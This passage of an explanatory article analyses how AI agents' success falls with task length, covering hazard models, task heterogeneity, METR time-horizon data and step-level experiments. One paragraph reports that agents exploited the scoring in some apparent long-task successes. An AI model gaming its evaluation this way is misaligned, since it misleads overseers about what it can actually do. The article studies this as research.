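If the hazard falls during a task instead of staying constant, agents look better on long tasks but worse on short, routine tasks that have to be right almost every time. Under a constant hazard, someone who needs 99% reliability can give the agent tasks that take a person up to about four minutes. Under a falling hazard with a Weibull shape of 0.6, that limit drops to 16 seconds, but the chance of success on a 20-hour task rises from 6% to 20%.

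In the table, the Weibull and logistic 99% horizons differ only by a factor of two, because the example forces the curves to agree at both 50% and 80%. Curves fitted separately to the data need not agree at either point, and Ord reports that the Weibull's 99% horizon is one-twentieth of the logistic's. He calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain" because the data don't show which curve is right, although he finds the Weibull slightly more plausible.

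These differences also affect forecasts of when agents will become reliable. Ord estimated that the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did, assuming a constant hazard and a doubling time of seven months. With a Weibull shape of 0.6, the wait is about six years. If horizons instead double every 3.6 months, as METR's latest results suggest, the wait is a little under two years with a constant hazard and about three with the Weibull. All four estimates assume that the curve keeps the same shape as horizons lengthen.

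### Why the data cannot settle the extremes

On very short tasks, the two curves predict different failure rates, but both rates are too low for METR's tasks to tell them apart. On a 16-second task, the agent in the example should fail about once in 1,600 attempts under a constant hazard and once in 100 with a Weibull shape of 0.6. If the agent attempted each of METR's 66 shortest tasks once, either curve would predict fewer than one failure. Repeating the same 66 tasks helps only a little, because an agent that can do a task once can usually do it again. METR says the very short tasks needed to measure a 99% horizon are also hard to design and hard to time people on.

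The curves may also be inaccurate for trivial tasks. All of them put success at 100% for tasks of zero length, but agents occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy. METR tried a version of its curve with a ceiling of 99.5%, inspired by research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks between once in 200 and once in 100 attempts. An agent that fails even the simplest task more than once in 100 attempts has no 99% horizon, however long its 50% horizon is.

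For long tasks, the 50% horizon itself is too uncertain to distinguish between the curves in the table. In January 2026, METR estimated Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. Even if we knew the hazard was constant, the chance of success on a 20-hour task would range from below 1% at the bottom of that interval to 32% at the top. That range is wider than the spread between the curves.

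Some apparent successes on long tasks also come from cheating. According to Metavert, METR's reviewers judged that in at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours, the agent had exploited the scoring instead of doing the work. Counting such runs as successes flattens the far end of the curve, just as a falling hazard would. eWeek reported in July 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a horizon of 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success.

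Longer tasks would help distinguish the two curves more than additional tasks of the usual length. At 20 hours, the Weibull predicts 20% success and the logistic 27%, and telling them apart would take a few hundred varied tasks. At 100 hours, the predictions are 1.5% and 10%, and a hundred tasks would probably be enough. All the fits described here used a suite with no task longer than 30 hours. Kinniment and colleagues have since added much longer ones, but the results can distinguish the curves only if reviewers catch the runs in which an agent cheated.

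## Can success rates at different task lengths show what happens within a task?

Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard because the Weibull curves that Hamilton fitted to METR's results had a falling hazard for every model. But nobody observed an agent's risk of failure falling during a task. Each task in METR's suite has a single length, METR grades a run only at its end, and the success rates at one hour and at two hours come from different tasks. The fitted hazard might fall because agents become less likely to fail as they work through a task, or because of task heterogeneity, meaning that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

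### How a mixture of tasks imitates a falling hazard

Suppose that, at every length, half of the tasks are easy for an agent and half are hard. Its half-life is four hours on the easy tasks and 30 minutes on the hard ones. The hazard is constant within every task, so Ord's original model is exactly right for each group. The average over both groups looks quite different:

| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average success | Forecast from the one-hour average, assuming a constant hazard |
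|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 84% | 25% | 55% | 55% |
| 2 hours | 71% | 6% | 38% | 30% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 0.4% | 25% | 9% |
| 8 hours | 25% | 0.002% | 12.5% | 0.8% |

At eight hours, the agent succeeds about 16 times as often as forecast. Someone who read the average success rates as a survival curve would conclude that 45% of runs fail in the first hour, followed by 29% of the remaining runs in the second, 21% in the third and 17% in the fourth. This apparent hourly failure rate falls because runs on hard tasks fail early, not because the agent becomes more reliable. Easy tasks make up 77% of the runs that survive the first hour and 92% of those that survive the second, so the apparent rate falls towards the rate for easy tasks alone, about 16% an hour.

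A Weibull curve drawn through the one-hour and four-hour averages has a shape parameter of 0.59. That is close to the 0.6 that Ord described as typical of AI agents, even though the true shape parameter within each of these tasks is 1.

Engineers and demographers have known about this effect for decades. Lindqvist (2006), in *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems*, traces engineers' awareness of it to a 1963 paper by Proschan. Pooled records from several aeroplanes showed a declining failure rate, and Proschan explained that this could happen even if each plane's rate was constant, as long as the rates differed between planes. *An Exact Poisson Mixture Representation of Siler Remaining Life Expectancy* (2026) credits Vaupel and Yashin with showing in 1985 that a population's death rate can fall while each person's risk stays constant, because the people at higher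 risk die sooner.

The two explanations have different consequences for someone supervising an agent. If the hazard declines over the course of a task, an agent that has worked correctly for two hours deserves more trust in the third. If the decline comes only from mixing easy and hard tasks, two good hours suggest that the task is easy but don't make the rest of it safer, so a supervisor who already knows the task is hard should be as worried as at the start.

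### How much tasks of the same length differ

METR's results mix tasks with very different chances of success, even among tasks of similar length. For example, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon, never solved another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. METR runs each task six times. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of solving each of these tasks, all six runs would have ended the same way on only about 3% of them, rather than about two-thirds.

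Nguyen and Fithian found similar agreement between runs across METR's whole suite. In 83% of pairings of an AI system with a task, all runs had the same result. If success depended only on a task's length and runs were independent, the expected share would be about 60%. Even that figure is high because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given system.

Newer models also do consistently well on some tasks and consistently badly on others. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a working day in a simulated organisation, with 100 tasks whose difficulty lay in dealing with colleagues. The best agent, OpenAI's Astra 6.2 at its highest effort, passed 68% of single runs. If it had been equally likely to pass every task, it would have passed all three of its runs on 32% of tasks and at least one on 97%. It actually passed all three on 50% and at least one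 on 84%. In one of the inconsistent tasks, the agent played a television programming director. It passed every check in one run, but in the other two it offered an advertiser a replacement slot that the sales manager hadn't approved.

Saying that an agent "always" or "never" solves a task describes only the runs that were made. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), which reports experiments on a small coding agent, notes that a task the agent solves one time in ten has a 43% chance of going unsolved in eight runs. The agent failed 83 of 128 tasks in all eight of its runs. Modified versions of the agent then made eight more attempts at each of those 83 tasks and solved seven of them at least once.

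Length is an even weaker guide to difficulty in some other work. On the SWE-Lancer benchmark, OpenAI found no correlation between a model's success rate and a task's monetary value, which should roughly track the hours an engineer needs. The METR post on misreadings of time horizons mentions this result, and its author still doesn't know the reason for it.

Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises with task length between 2 and 30 minutes in METR's own suite. If success rates at different lengths are read as a survival curve, this would mean that an agent that gets through the first two minutes of a task rarely fails before the 30-minute mark, then starts failing more often again. It's hard to see why any agent would behave like that. More likely, the suite's 30-minute tasks are different work from its 2-minute tasks, and not much harder for a machine.

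Researchers disagree about how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) refitted METR's results with a separate difficulty for each task. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was about 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length, but only 0.8 minutes when Moss averaged over easy and hard tasks. A statistician who does some work with METR replied that a similar statistical model had given 80% horizons for recent AI models that were about twice as long as METR's own, not many times shorter. The statistician guessed that Moss had counted errors in METR's estimated task lengths as differences in difficulty. If so, difficulty varies less than Moss estimated, though still enough to matter.

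### One curve fits falling, constant and rising hazards

The two-group example shows that mixing can flatten a curve. Zhao proved a stronger result: mixing can reproduce METR's logistic curve exactly. In terms of task length t and the 50% horizon h, that curve is:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The case β = 1 is easy to check. Suppose that each task has a constant hazard λ, so the agent succeeds with probability e^(−λt), and that λ varies between tasks according to an exponential distribution with mean 1/h. Most tasks are then fairly easy and a few are very hard. Averaging over all of them gives:

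∫ e^(−λt) × h e^(−λh) dλ = h / (h + t) = 1 / (1 + t/h)

This is METR's curve with β = 1. Its hazard falls steadily, even though each task's hazard is constant. Zhao shows that some mixture of constant hazards reproduces the curve whenever β is 1 or less, as it is in METR's curves for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

Even if the hazard rises within every task, a mixture of tasks may not show it. In Zhao's model, the hazard has the same Weibull shape, k, in every task but is multiplied by a difficulty factor, or frailty, that varies between tasks. With a suitable spread of difficulty, any k of at least β can produce the logistic curve. A curve with β = 0.8 therefore fits a falling hazard (k = 0.8), a constant one (k = 1) and a rising one (k = 2) equally well.

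The same goes for the Weibull fits that convinced Ord. A fitted shape of 0.6 means the shape within tasks is at least 0.6 and could be well above 1. When Zhao simulated tasks of varying difficulty, each with a constant hazard, the Weibull fit gave a shape of 0.53. Collecting more results of the same kind wouldn't help distinguish the rival explanations, because they predict the same success rate at every length.

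### What repeated runs add

Running the same task repeatedly helps, because it shows how much tasks differ in difficulty. The more they differ, the more of the flatness in the curve of success rate against task length comes from mixing easy and hard tasks, and the more steeply success must fall with length among tasks of the same difficulty.

Zhao's method tests whether the hazard is constant within a task. If it is, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as a single run of a two-hour task of the same kind, because the total risk is the same. This holds even for a mixture of easy and hard tasks. In the earlier example, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed 71% of the time if the task is easy and 6% if it is hard. The average is 38%, which equals the success rate of single runs on two-hour tasks.

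If the hazard falls during a task, the second hour is safer than the first, so an agent is less likely to complete two separate one-hour tasks than one two-hour task. With a Weibull hazard with shape parameter k, its chance of completing both one-hour tasks equals its chance of completing a single task of 2^(1/k) hours, or about 3 hours 10 minutes when k is 0.6. If the hazard rises, the matching task is shorter than two hours, at about 1 hour 25 minutes when k is 2.

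GPT-5's results on tasks near its horizon allow a rough version of this test. METR's original curve for GPT-5 had a slope β of about 0.8. With that slope, two runs of a task at the 50% horizon should both succeed 33% of the time if k is 0.8, 36% if k is 1 and 43% if k is 2. If GPT-5 averaged 50% on its inconsistent tasks, the division into thirds implies that both runs succeed between 40% and 44% of the time. This suggests a rising hazard, but "about a third" is too imprecise to rely on.

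### The prefix assumption

The test compares one-hour tasks with two-hour tasks and treats a two-hour task as a one-hour task with another hour added. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption. It requires the first steps of a long task to be as hard as they would be if they were the whole task.

Suppose that an agent succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 50% of two-hour tasks, and that tasks of the same length are all alike. Under the prefix assumption, the first hour of a two-hour task is like a one-hour task, so 80% of runs survive it. Since 50% of runs succeed overall, 62.5% of those survivors also get through the second hour. The hazard, meaning the chance that a run still going at the start of an hour fails during it, therefore rises from 20% in the first hour to 37.5% in the second.

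But the two-hour tasks may have longer instructions and larger codebases, which make every minute harder. Then 71% of runs might still be correct after the first hour and 71% of those after the second, which also gives 50% overall. The hazard would be constant within the task, and success would fall faster than a half-life predicts only because longer tasks are harder throughout. To tell which explanation is right, an observer would have to check whether 80% or 71% of runs were still correct after one hour.

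Better statistics can't replace that check. Zhao proves that if lengthening a task never improves an agent's chance of finishing it, some model that satisfies the prefix assumption will fit the final results perfectly, even when the assumption is false. Final results can refute the assumption only in special cases, such as when an agent does better on longer tasks than on shorter ones.

Researchers could test this assumption by giving an agent tasks of different lengths that begin the same way and recording whether its runs are still correct at a fixed point. The cleanest test would use two lengths of the same task. METR's tasks each have only one length, but Zhao built artificial tasks with two, and the assumption failed on them.

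### What METR's runs show if the assumption holds

Zhao applied the two-run comparison to METR's two public collections of runs, one from the original suite and one from the enlarged suite of January 2026. The collections share 155 tasks, so the second isn't an independent replication of the first.

Zhao found no sign of a falling hazard in either. Zhao varied the choice of tasks, the weights and the treatment of faulty runs, which produced 626 usable estimates, one for each combination of a model and a set of choices. None of the 95% intervals lay entirely on the side of a falling hazard. Zhao stresses that this is not evidence against a falling hazard, since the count of intervals showing no clear fall includes those that cover both falling and rising hazards.

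Zhao's results for the strongest models, those with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes, suggest a rising hazard. In the main analysis, the interval lay entirely on the rising side for all five such models in the older collection and nine of the ten in the newer one. The table converts some of Zhao's estimates for the newer collection into matching lengths. A matching length is the task length at which a model is as likely to succeed once as it is to succeed twice in a row on a one-hour task. If the hazard were constant, it would be 120 minutes.

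| Model | Matching length | 95% interval | Estimated shape k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 100 min | 86 to 126 min | 1.3 |
| GPT-5 | 83 min | 72 to 102 min | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77 min | 69 to 88 min | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87 min | 73 to 114 min | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 82 min | 69 to 119 min | 2.2 |

METR's Weibull fits for Claude Opus 4.6 implied a shape parameter between about 0.5 and 0.66, but they ignored differences between tasks of the same length. Allowing for those differences roughly triples the parameter.

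Zhao describes two other analyses of METR's runs that also suggest shapes above 1. Merlet Echavarría estimated the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in all four runs. Averaged over models, this length was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon, whereas a constant hazard would make it four times shorter. An anonymous paper under review estimated the spread of difficulty by a different method and found shapes above 1. These analyses are useful checks on Zhao's calculation, but they add little new evidence because they use the same runs.

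Besides the prefix assumption, the result requires runs of the same task to be independent of each other. If METR launched several runs together and a shared technical fault ruined them all, the extra agreement would look like a rising hazard. To check for this, Zhao repeated the comparison using only pairs of runs from batches that started at different times. All five models in the older collection still had intervals on the rising side. In the newer collection, only five of the ten models had enough such pairs, and three of those five had intervals on the rising side.

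The result also depends on where the human times come from. When Zhao kept only tasks that METR had timed people on, the count fell to three of five models in the older collection and none of ten in the newer one. Zhao suggests that errors in the human times or the mix of tasks might be responsible, but hasn't established either. Ordinary random errors in the times should make a rising hazard harder to find, so they wouldn't explain finding one that isn't there.

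Zhao's model also assumes that the spread of difficulty is the same at every task length and that average success follows METR's logistic curve. The flat stretch Nguyen and Fithian describe is a reason to doubt the second assumption. Leaving out tasks shorter than eight minutes, which removes part of that stretch, made little difference. Nine of the ten newer models still had intervals on the rising side. Zhao also did not correct for the large number of intervals, some of which could fall on one side by chance.

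The argument against inferring a falling hazard from METR's curve is therefore much stronger than the argument that the hazard rises. The first relies only on the mathematics of mixtures and the fact that tasks of the same length differ. The argument for a rising hazard fails in the newer collection once Zhao drops the tasks with estimated times, and it depends throughout on an assumption that nobody has tested on METR's tasks.

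### What this does to the compounding explanation

In his 2025 paper, Ord took the good fit of a constant hazard as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, any one of which can cause the whole task to fail. He also thought it suggested that agents were bad at recovering from earlier mistakes. A falling hazard would seem to count against both ideas. But if the curve of success rate against task length can't reveal the hazard within a task, it isn't reliable evidence for or against either idea.

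METR's curve is compatible with compounding. It could come from agents that fail at a small, constant rate on every step, across tasks of varied difficulty. It could also come from agents with a rising hazard, meaning that their early mistakes make later ones more likely.

Success rates could also fall with task length without errors accumulating. Each task might depend on one skill that the agent either has or lacks, and longer tasks might tend to need rarer skills. Every run of a given task would then end the same way. GPT-5's results were inconsistent on a third of the tasks, so chance clearly affects some tasks and this explanation can't hold for all of them. But that doesn't show how much of the overall decline comes from chance errors and how much from missing skills.

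Consistent failure also doesn't show whether an agent lacks an essential skill or just makes occasional errors at steps it can usually do. An agent that gets each of 500 necessary steps right 99% of the time will complete the task in fewer than one run in a hundred, so it will fail six runs in a row about 96% of the time. An agent that lacks an essential skill will fail all six, so the two records will usually look identical.

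The repeated runs rule out the simplest use of S = pⁿ, which assumes that all tasks of a given length have the same number of steps and the same success rate per step. Under that assumption, every two-hour task would have the same chance of success, but GPT-5 always completes some of them and never completes others. The multiplication can still hold within each task if the rates differ between tasks, but evidence for that has to come from grading the steps within a run.

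## Does the failure rate per step stay the same as a task gets longer?

Sinha and colleagues graded every step of their running-total task to find out whether failures become more likely as the task goes on. In this version, the model gets one word per turn, looks up its number (from −99 to 99) in a dictionary of 100 words, and reports the new total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct answers are 88 and 57.

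The task tests only execution, which means carrying out known steps. The dictionary supplies all the knowledge the model needs and the sequence of words supplies the plan, so missing knowledge or bad planning can't explain a failure. The researchers tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The models had to answer without first writing out any reasoning.

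All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant success rate of 99% per step would take 69 turns before more than half of its runs contained a mistake.

That result alone doesn't show a rising failure rate, because a constant success rate of about 95.5% per turn would also halve success by turn 15. So Sinha and colleagues measured how often a model added the new number correctly to its own previous total, even if that total was already wrong. This separates new mistakes from inherited ones. *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026) describes a 64-step run of a similar adding task in which 45 answers were wrong. The model lacked a value it needed in 19 of them, and the other 26 followed from earlier errors.

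Even when inherited errors didn't count, accuracy fell over successive turns, so the failure rate per step was rising. The individual operations didn't cause the decline, because models stayed nearly perfect over many turns when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. Their accuracy declined slowly when they had to keep a running total of numbers given to them directly, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up.

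### How earlier errors affect later steps

Sinha and colleagues considered two explanations for the decline. Models might do worse simply because the conversation is longer, or they might make more mistakes because the conversation contains their earlier ones. To separate these effects, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with ones they had written, controlling the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

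Task length and earlier errors both lowered accuracy. Even when the history contained no errors, models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning.

Task length alone affected larger models less than smaller ones. With a correct history, three models of more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were still nearly perfect at turn 100. But their accuracy fell as the researchers added wrong answers to the history, just as the smaller models' accuracy had.

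Reasoning before each answer removed self-conditioning in the Qwen3 models. Their accuracy at turn 100 didn't fall even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that such models are trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results rather than likely continuations of a text. Another is that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works out each turn afresh. Written reasoning alone wasn't enough, because Gemma3 models prompted to reason step by step still did worse after errors.

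Rahman and colleagues had already labeled real agents' runs and found that errors tend to follow errors, but a difficult stretch of work would produce the same pattern. Sinha and colleagues planted errors themselves and showed that earlier errors can cause later ones.

Self-conditioning can't lower the chance of a perfect run, however, because the history in such a run contains no errors. Only the decline in accuracy that occurs with a correct history can do that. For the three largest models, that decline was close to zero over 100 turns, so their accuracy fell mostly in runs that already contained errors. Self-conditioning therefore matters most for tasks in which an agent can still succeed after making a mistake.

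Many agent tasks are like that. Sinha and colleagues reviewed failed runs that other researchers had annotated, and estimate that agents kept repeating earlier mistakes in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). These are rough judgments made by hand, and an agent might also repeat a mistake because it lacks a skill.

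### The older account from imitation learning

In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell, robotics researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, described a related problem in imitation learning, in which a program learns a task by copying an expert. For example, recordings of a good driver mostly show a car in the middle of its lane. If a program trained on those recordings drifts towards the edge, it is in a situation that was rare in its training, so it is more likely to make another mistake and drift further. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey that cites later work by Ross, applies the same reasoning to language-model agents.

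Ross and Bagnell showed that the expected number of mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a program errs on 1% of steps while it is on the expert's path, and gets every step wrong after its first error. It makes 0.53 errors on average over 10 steps and 1.97 over 20, nearly four times as many. If errors were independent, doubling the length would only double the average, from 0.1 to 0.2. The chance of a perfect run is the same in both cases, 90% for 10 steps and 82% for 20, so the extra mistakes all occur in runs that have already gone wrong.

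In 2011, Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy in which the program acts for itself, the expert says what it should have done in the situations it reached, and the program trains on those answers too. Reinforcement learning also exposes a model to the consequences of its own mistakes, which may be why the reasoning models in Sinha and colleagues' experiment were less affected by their own earlier mistakes.

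The two accounts differ on why errors lead to more errors. In Ross and Bagnell's account, the program does badly because the situation is unfamiliar. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a language model continues whatever pattern it sees, so a history full of wrong answers makes another wrong answer likely. If they are right, a model that predicts text better won't necessarily make fewer mistakes, which fits their finding that larger models remained vulnerable.

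### Tests from 2026

The closest follow-up, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026), still used a small model from 2025. It gave Qwen3-8B a 400-step bookkeeping task without letting the model reason first. At each step the model had to number a record, add two figures, and say whether the record's code had appeared before. Serval scored these parts separately and tracked the rate of first errors in each, which determines how many runs stay error-free.

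Of the three kinds of error, only errors in recognising repeated codes clearly became more common as the runs went on. The rate of first errors of this kind rose from 0.19% of steps in the first half to 1.1% in the second. Thirteen of the 20 runs got through the first 200 steps without one. If the rate had stayed the same, eight or nine of those 13 would have finished without one, but only one did. Errors in processing the current record may have become slightly more common, but the data are also compatible with no change. The numbering was right in all 8,000 steps of the 20 runs.

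Much of this rise came from the steps getting harder. A code from 300 steps earlier can reappear only late in the task, when the model also has more old codes to confuse with new ones. For codes that had appeared 5 or 40 steps earlier, the model missed no more repeats in the second half of the task than in the first.

Numbering the records was less reliable than its perfect score suggested. When Serval placed a block of irrelevant text before each record, the model miscounted in every run. When Serval instead raised one past count by ten, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. Reminding the model of the exact count before each record fixed this error within two steps.

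A constant failure rate sometimes fits the data. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) examined a kind of carry that models sometimes get wrong when adding long numbers. For some models, the mistakes looked as if each such carry had the same independent chance of going wrong, which is the assumption behind pⁿ.

*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tested a longer chain of exact steps. In the test, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, computed MD5, a procedure that turns a text into a fixed-length code. The model had to make 196 tool calls in order and carry four large numbers from each call to the next. With one provider's service, 34 runs produced an answer, and 21 of those answers were correct. If the failure rate were constant, that would mean 99.75% success per call. Another 71 sessions produced no answer, but the researchers aborted some of these during development.

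The failures were spread unevenly. In seven of the long runs, the model skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47 of the procedure's 64 rounds, and it never did this in a successful run. A test that stopped at round 39 would not have revealed this weakness, however many times the researchers repeated it.

Pai and Xian also found that success collapsed when they removed the model's earlier reasoning, whereas the reasoning models in Sinha and colleagues' experiment did well without theirs. Moving the same reasoning, word for word, into the model's visible messages didn't help, so missing information can't fully explain the collapse. Perhaps the model had learned to rely on finding its reasoning in one particular place.

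Researchers can use more recent models to test whether hiding errors helps. In Sinha and colleagues' task, accuracy improved when the model could see only the last few turns, and therefore fewer of its mistakes. But an agent's mistakes also change files, bookings or databases, and hiding the mistakes from the model doesn't undo those changes.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over at 319 points where another agent filling in a plan had already entered a wrong value. After a note explaining the error and giving the correct value, the new model got 66% of the next few entries right, compared with 51% after a note without content. Rewriting the record to show that the agent had entered the correct value, while the plan still held the wrong one, lowered the success rate from 50%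 to 44%. Because the models were continuing another model's work, the experiment doesn't show how they respond to their own mistakes.

Leading models still score lower as the number of steps grows. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests them on writing code for simulated 3D worlds in which one event must lead to the next. On one set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's scores on 13-step chains were about a fifth of its scores on short ones. Its scores fell less when it ran in OpenAI's Codex CLI scaffold. A constant failure rate per step would also produce lower scores on longer chains, so these results don't show that the rate rises.

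### The same steps in a longer task

In the experiments so far, late steps come after more text and often after more errors. Zhao instead tested the prefix assumption directly, by asking whether an early step becomes harder just because more steps will follow it.

In Zhao's task, the model starts with a number and, at each step, multiplies the current result by a number from one list and adds a number from another. It receives both lists and must report every intermediate result. A 24-step problem is the first 24 steps of a 48-step problem, with the same numbers.

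In the pilot, Qwen3-8B, this time with reasoning switched on, attempted 100 such problems eight times at each length. When the task had 24 steps, it got them all right in 697 of 800 runs. When the same 24 steps began a 48-step task, it got them all right in 573 of 800 runs.

Every problem appears at both lengths, so the gap can't come from the longer group having harder problems. The model did worse on the longer version of 65 problems, better on 17 and equally well on 18. If length made no difference, it would have done better about as often as it did worse.

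Zhao ran three more experiments on new problems and preregistered the main tests in all four, fixing them in writing before seeing the results. The table shows how many percentage points the success rate on the shared steps fell in the longer task.

| Experiment | Model | Task lengths | Drop on the shared steps | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 15.5 | 10.7 to 20.1 |
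| Replication, same settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 14.0 | 9.8 to 18.4 |
| Replication, developer's recommended settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 12.8 | 8.3 to 17.6 |
| Search for the cause | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 9.5 | 5.1 to 14.1 |
| Second model | gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 | 26.0 to 36.7 |

Under the recommended settings, Qwen3-8B did equally well on the first six steps whether the task had 24 steps or 48. The difference over the first 24 steps came almost entirely from steps 19 to 24. Among runs still correct after step 18, 1.8% failed in those steps when the task ended at step 24, compared with 13.4% when it continued to step 48.

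A 48-step problem has longer lists than a 24-step one and also requires the model to report more results. To separate these effects, Zhao gave the model the long lists but asked for only the first 24 results. For Qwen3-8B, the longer lists accounted for a drop of 11.5 points, and the request for more results accounted for only 1.3, which could easily be chance. An added instruction to stop after 24 results seemed to help slightly, which is why the total drop was 9.5 points rather than 12.8. The longer lists added just 144 tokens to the prompt, far fewer than models can handle. They may make it harder to find the right entry, but they also led the model to write 42% more text, and we can't tell from this experiment which of these caused the errors.

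For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists lowered accuracy by 16.9 points and the request for more results lowered it by another 11.4. Some of the 11.4-point drop may come from the 69 of 800 runs in the 96-step task that had no readable answer. Even if all 69 had been right on the shared steps, the total drop would have been at least 22.8 points.

The failure rate per step also rose within runs. In the pilot's 48-step tasks, the share of runs with every step right was about 50 percentage points lower than it would have been if the second half had had the same failure rate as the first. When Zhao gave the model the correct result of step 24 and set the remaining 24 steps as a new task, its failure rate fell back to the level of a short task.

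These results weaken the evidence that METR's data show a rising hazard. Zhao reanalysed one experiment in the form of METR's data, using only one length for each problem and grading only the final result. This gave an estimated Weibull shape of 7.5, compared with 4.2 from the graded steps within runs. If METR's longer tasks also have harder early steps, Zhao's shape estimates from METR's runs are too high.

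How far this carries over to agents is unknown. Zhao tested two open models on one artificial task, without tools or any feedback that might expose a mistake. The longer instructions and larger codebases of long software tasks might have the same effect as Zhao's longer lists, but nobody has tested this. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because Qwen3-8B failed in steps 19 to 24 three times as often on another set of 24-step problems as on the first set, under the same conditions.

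### Where agents' long runs break down

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on lengthened versions of short tasks in web browsing, operating systems, databases and robotics. They lengthened the tasks by adding intermediate steps or joining several tasks together. For web browsing and operating systems, they lengthened only tasks that GPT-5-mini had completed in an earlier run.

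Success usually declined gradually at first and then dropped sharply, at a length that depended on the kind of work. The drop came after very few additions in web tasks, and later in operating system and database tasks. In the robotics tasks, GPT-5-mini's success rate went from 93% at the shortest length to 41%, 26% and 7% at the next three. If each increase had only added another subtask as easy as the first, those three rates would have been about 86%, 79% and 74%.

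The robotics result is weaker evidence of a rising failure rate than it looks. The model wrote the whole plan before a simulator carried it out, so the model could not respond when something went wrong. Joining tasks can also create new difficulties, since a robot that stacks one block may knock over another. The web and operating-system tests exaggerate the fall because they used tasks that the agent had already completed, and some of those earlier successes were probably lucky.

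Wang and colleagues also used a language model to label the causes of failure, after checking its labels against a person's on 40 runs. It attributed 72.5% of failures to problems during execution, such as poor plans, misread instructions and the build-up of earlier mistakes. The other 27.5% involved memory limits, forgotten instructions or false assumptions. Poor planning and forgetting became more prominent as tasks got longer.

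One web agent's task included finding the total of its user's latest cancelled order. It found the total, $365.42, but decided to visit the video games section before reporting it. It had already made the same detour twice, and it continued until it reached its 60-step limit. Every click worked, so a grader that only checked whether individual actions succeeded would have found little wrong.

### Whether success ends up above or below pⁿ

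If short tests show that an agent fails on 1% of steps, the formula predicts 37% success on a 100-step task. The table shows how that figure changes if the failure rate isn't constant or errors aren't final. The sizes of the changes are illustrative.

| What happens in the 100-step task | Success |
|---|---|
| The failure rate stays at 1% and every error is fatal | 37% |
| The failure rate rises steadily from 1% to 3% | 13% |
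| The longer task raises the failure rate to 1.5% throughout | 22% |
| One step has a 50% failure rate | 18% |
| The agent repairs four in five errors | 82% |
| The agent repairs only two in five, because earlier errors mislead it | 55% |

Success falls below pⁿ only if steps become more likely to fail before the agent has made any mistake. This can happen because inputs get longer or because later steps are inherently harder. Self-conditioning starts only after a mistake, so it doesn't affect runs without mistakes, which still succeed. It can remove some or all of the benefit of repairing errors, as in the last row, but it can't push success below pⁿ, which is 37% in this example.

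The accuracy of pⁿ also depends on where p comes from. Averaging over all the steps of long runs makes pⁿ too low, as Rahman and colleagues' data showed. If p comes from short tasks and length makes steps harder, pⁿ is too high.

Both kinds of error are large in practice. In Zhao's pilot, Qwen3-8B completed 87% of the 24-step tasks, which implies about 76% success over 48 steps at a constant failure rate per step, but Zhao's figures put the true rate at 22% or less. In APIFlow-Bench, the models did much better than multiplication predicted. Every step counted in Zhao's task, and nothing alerted the model to a mistake. The APIFlow-Bench agents worked with services that responded to them, and some of their jobs didn't affect the grade. Chen and colleagues consider it an open question whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks.

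## What does a low end-to-end score reveal about competence at single steps?

Most tests of agents grade only the finished task, so anyone who wants to know how well an agent does the parts has to work backwards from the final score. If every step has the same success rate, turning S = pⁿ around gives:

p = S^(1/n)

The table shows the success rate per step that this formula implies.

| End-to-end result | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
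|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 93% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 10% success | 79% | 95.5% | 98.9% |
| 1% success | 63% | 91% | 98% |
| No success in 20 runs (upper bound) | 82% | 96% | 99% |

An agent that completes a task in only 1% of its runs may be getting 91% of the steps right if the task has 50 steps, or 98% if it has 200. Both figures could describe the same task, divided into larger or smaller steps.

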